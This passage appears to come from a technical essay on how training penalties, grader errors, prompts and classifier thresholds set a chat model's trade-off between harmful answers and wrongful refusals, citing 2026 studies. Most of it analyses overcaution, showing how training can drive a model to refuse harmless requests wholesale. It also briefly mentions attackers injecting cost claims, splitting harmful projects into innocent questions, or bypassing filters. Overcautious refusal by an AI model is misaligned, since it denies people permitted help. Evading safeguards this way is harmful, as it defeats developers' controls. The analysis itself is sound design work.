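A grader's mistakes can change the ratio considerably. Suppose it recognises a share t of harmful answers and wrongly marks a share f of harmless answers as harmful, but always recognises a wrongful refusal. Answering then has an average penalty of pRt + (1 − p)Rf, and refusing has a penalty of 1 − p. The model earns the most reward by acting on an effective ratio of

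tR / (1 − fR).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.005, a penalty of 9 gives an effective ratio of 8.5, while a penalty of 99 gives 176. If f rises to 0.02, the penalty of 9 still gives a reasonable 9.9. With a penalty of 99, however, the average penalty for answering a harmless request is 1.98, more than the penalty for refusing it, so refusing every request minimizes the model's average penalty. These error rates are invented, but f must stay below 1/R for any grader of this kind, so a high ratio requires a grader that seldom raises false alarms.

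Developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, usually by penalising changes in the probabilities of its responses. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, work out what such a limit does when a model chooses between two responses. For refusals, their formula becomes

new log-odds of refusing = old log-odds + η × (reward for refusing − reward for answering),

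where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering, and η is larger when the limit is looser. Lu and Jiang derive this for one training step. If the penalty always refers to the original model, as is common in RLHF, the same formula describes the best possible model at the end of training.

For the lock question, with p = 0.05 and a penalty of 99, refusing has an expected reward of −0.95 and answering −4.95, a difference of 4. If the original model refused 1% of the time and η is 1, the trained model will refuse 36% of the time, although at the agreed ratio it should always refuse. It would refuse more often than it answers only if p exceeded 5.6%, as if R were about 17. Loosening the limit to η = 10 would raise the effective R to about 68.

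The starting point can also make a model too cautious. A model that originally refused 90% of lock questions would still refuse 85% of them after training with a penalty of 9 and η = 1, although a party with R = 9 wants them answered.

The choice of training prompts also changes the ratio. If burglars send half of the lock questions in training but only 5% in actual use, the odds of harm are 19 times higher in training than in use. A penalty of 9 then acts as a ratio of 171. Elkan's formula for base rates can correct a classifier's output for this afterwards, but a chat model that only answers or refuses outputs no probability to correct.

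### Interference between objectives

Chat models usually learn several objectives at once, and the other objectives can affect how a weight works. Lu and Jiang trained small language models on combinations of objectives such as accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They used nine established methods of combining the rewards or gradients, including a fixed weighted sum, a Lagrangian method and Nash-MTL.

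Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base answered 54% of mathematics problems correctly after training for accuracy alone. With equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness, it reached about 50% and then fell to 36%, while its answers became much shorter. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference. It occurred in 19 of 30 runs on these problems, and 18 of those 19 were on two closely related models. On a third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most methods improved all three objectives under the same procedure, so the effect of the same weights can depend on the model.

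They explain part of this with a rule about the covariance between an objective's reward and the total reward. Over a small training step, an objective improves if the responses that do well on it also tend to have a high total reward, and gets worse if they tend to have a low one. The total depends on the objective's own weight and on all the other objectives.

When a model only chooses between answering and refusing, the covariance is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the share of requests it refuses. This factor is 0.25 when the model refuses half of requests and about 0.001 when it refuses 99.9% of them. In the second case, changing the weight has little immediate effect because the model hardly ever produces an answer that training could reward. The rule describes only one small training step, and Lu and Jiang found that it didn't predict every decline over a whole run.

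Lowering an objective's weight can raise its score. In Lu and Jiang's test of how well models follow instructions, the conciseness score was 0.904 at a weight of 0.33, 0.863 at 0.31, and 0.957 at 0.20. A response counted as concise if it was shorter than the average response during that model's training, so the standard differed between runs.

Raising a weight doesn't always help either. Lu and Jiang developed a controller, COVER, that increases an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. On the mathematics problems, increasing accuracy's share of the total weight from 33% to 38% did not clearly change final accuracy. Increasing it to 74% raised accuracy from 36% to 44% but reduced conciseness somewhat. In a summarisation task, the share for covering the source's main points rose to 68%, but the model's summaries still shrank to about four words or word fragments.

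These experiments provide only indirect evidence about refusals. The only test that included safety measured toxic language, not whether the model helped with harmful requests. The model's harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training and stayed there when COVER raised the weight nearly sevenfold.

A developer should therefore measure the ratio that training produced. One way is to train two versions with slightly different penalties and compare their errors on traffic with a realistic share of harmful requests. Suppose a penalty of 80 gives 30 harmful outputs and 2,000 wrongful refusals, and a penalty of 120 gives 28 and 2,040. The second version adds 20 refusals for each harmful output it prevents. If the parties agreed on R = 99, they should want a more cautious model than either, even though both penalties were close to 99. The developer can keep raising the penalty until preventing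 one more harmful output adds about 99 refusals. Chance could easily account for a difference of two harmful outputs, so the comparison needs a large test set or repeated training.

### Ratios stated in the prompt

Telling the model the ratio in its instructions would be simpler. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this on medical triage, where a model decides whether to send a patient to an emergency department. A missed emergency corresponds to a harmful output, and an unnecessary referral corresponds to a wrongful refusal.

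They used written cases from an earlier study and asked each model two questions in separate conversations. The first asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. The second asked for a recommendation, either with no ratio or with one of seven ratios from 0.01 to 100 stated in plain language. The researchers then calculated which ratio best explained the model's recommendations, given its own probabilities. For example, if a model refers patients whenever its estimate exceeds 1/11, its recovered ratio is 10.

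The results differed widely between models. With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, the recovered ratios for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models stayed high and hardly changed with the stated ratio. The recovered ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was 0.1 or 100. The results near 100 are the ones that matter for a developer whose parties agree on a ratio of 99.

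When the prompt gave no ratio, the models' implied ratios also varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so leaving R out of the instructions doesn't make a model neutral.

The study also shows how much a default can matter. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, could rank the cases by urgency very well. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals.

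A change of ratio alone would normally add some false alarms, so the ratio can't explain the whole improvement. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probability estimates would have allowed, and that they couldn't reproduce the service's undisclosed instructions. The main comparison included only 64 emergencies, which appear to represent just four medical situations, each written in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and race. The test of whether models follow a stated ratio used a broader set of 1,248 versions.

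Smaller models often make a more basic error, choosing an action that contradicts the probability they have just stated. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on decisions such as whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. They used 200 cases from 20 data sets, five pairs of error costs and eight ways of describing the choice. When the models answered without reasoning first, they made this error in between a quarter and a half of their decisions.

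The probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence about the case stayed the same. The average shift was 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. An upward shift of 0.16 would turn a 5% chance of burglary into 21% and make a model with R = 9 refuse a question it should answer. The stated ratio would then affect the decision twice, through the threshold and through the estimate.

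Fine-tuning reduced both problems. The researchers trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before seeing any costs and to choose the action that followed from it. After training with worked-out reasoning, three of the larger models applied the costs wrongly in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs were described in a familiar way. The skill transferred well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. Models trained to give short answers still made the wrong choice in 16% to 43% of cases when a whole class of descriptions was new. A developer who fine-tunes a model this way should therefore write R in the form the training examples used.

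Neither study tested refusals. A triage model has no strong tendency to withhold referrals, while a chat model may have learned to refuse some subjects regardless of its instructions. Attackers may also add their own claims about costs to a prompt. Even a model that applies the ratio perfectly to its own probabilities will make the wrong decisions if those probabilities are wrong.

### A separate estimate and an adjustable threshold

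These problems are reasons to prefer the second route from Elkan's work, in which a separate classifier estimates the probability of harm and the developer uses the ratio only to set the threshold. The developer can then train the classifier before the parties agree on R, and use its estimates in products with different thresholds.

A developer who has already trained a classifier with a weight w can often convert its output o back into a probability. For two classes, a formula from Autor and colleagues gives

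q = (o/w) / (o/w + 1 − o).

For the lock question, correcting for the weight of 99 changes the output from 0.84 to 0.05. The threshold can then be adjusted again, but the correction can't restore anything the weighting kept the network from learning.

The method depends on calibration, which means that requests with an estimate of 5% should turn out to be harmful 5% of the time. A model can rank requests well without being calibrated. In the triage study, the models gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time, yet most of their probabilities were poorly calibrated. If a classifier reports 0.2 for lock questions whose true probability of harm is 0.05, a model using a threshold of 0.1 will refuse them, even though a party with R = 9 would want them answered.

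Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital search for the threshold with the lowest total cost on cases that local experts have reviewed, as the scikit-learn example did for loans. This threshold can compensate for estimates that are consistently too high or too low. It stays valid only while the relationship between estimates and outcomes stays the same, so the hospital has to check it from time to time. A chat developer would have to check more often, because attackers change their wording once they learn what a filter blocks.

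Checking calibration also requires much more data at high ratios. Near a threshold of 0.1, a developer could label 1,000 requests and expect about 100 to be harmful, with a typical chance error of about 10% in that count. Near the third parties' threshold of 0.001, the same precision requires about 100,000 labelled requests.

For some requests, labelers can't determine the correct label. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient needed emergency care, but no one can tell from the text of a question about locks whether a burglar wrote it. If labelers guess at the intent, the classifier will learn to predict their guesses, and its estimates can be perfectly calibrated to the labels but wrong about burglaries. The developer would need outside evidence, such as account investigations or police records, to correct the estimates.

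A single probability may also be hard to define. A model can give partial help instead of only answering or refusing, so the classifier has to assess each possible response. It also has to assess the whole conversation, because a user can divide a harmful project into innocent-looking questions.

Even with a good estimate, the developer still has to decide how cautious to make the chat model itself. A filter can block an answer but can't produce one that the model refuses to write, so to offer a range of thresholds, the developer has to train the model to be at least as permissive as the loosest setting and rely on the filter for extra caution. Anyone who bypasses the filter or obtains the model's weights would then have the permissive model. For the most dangerous requests, it seems safer to train the model to refuse as well, even though the developer can't set the resulting ratio precisely.
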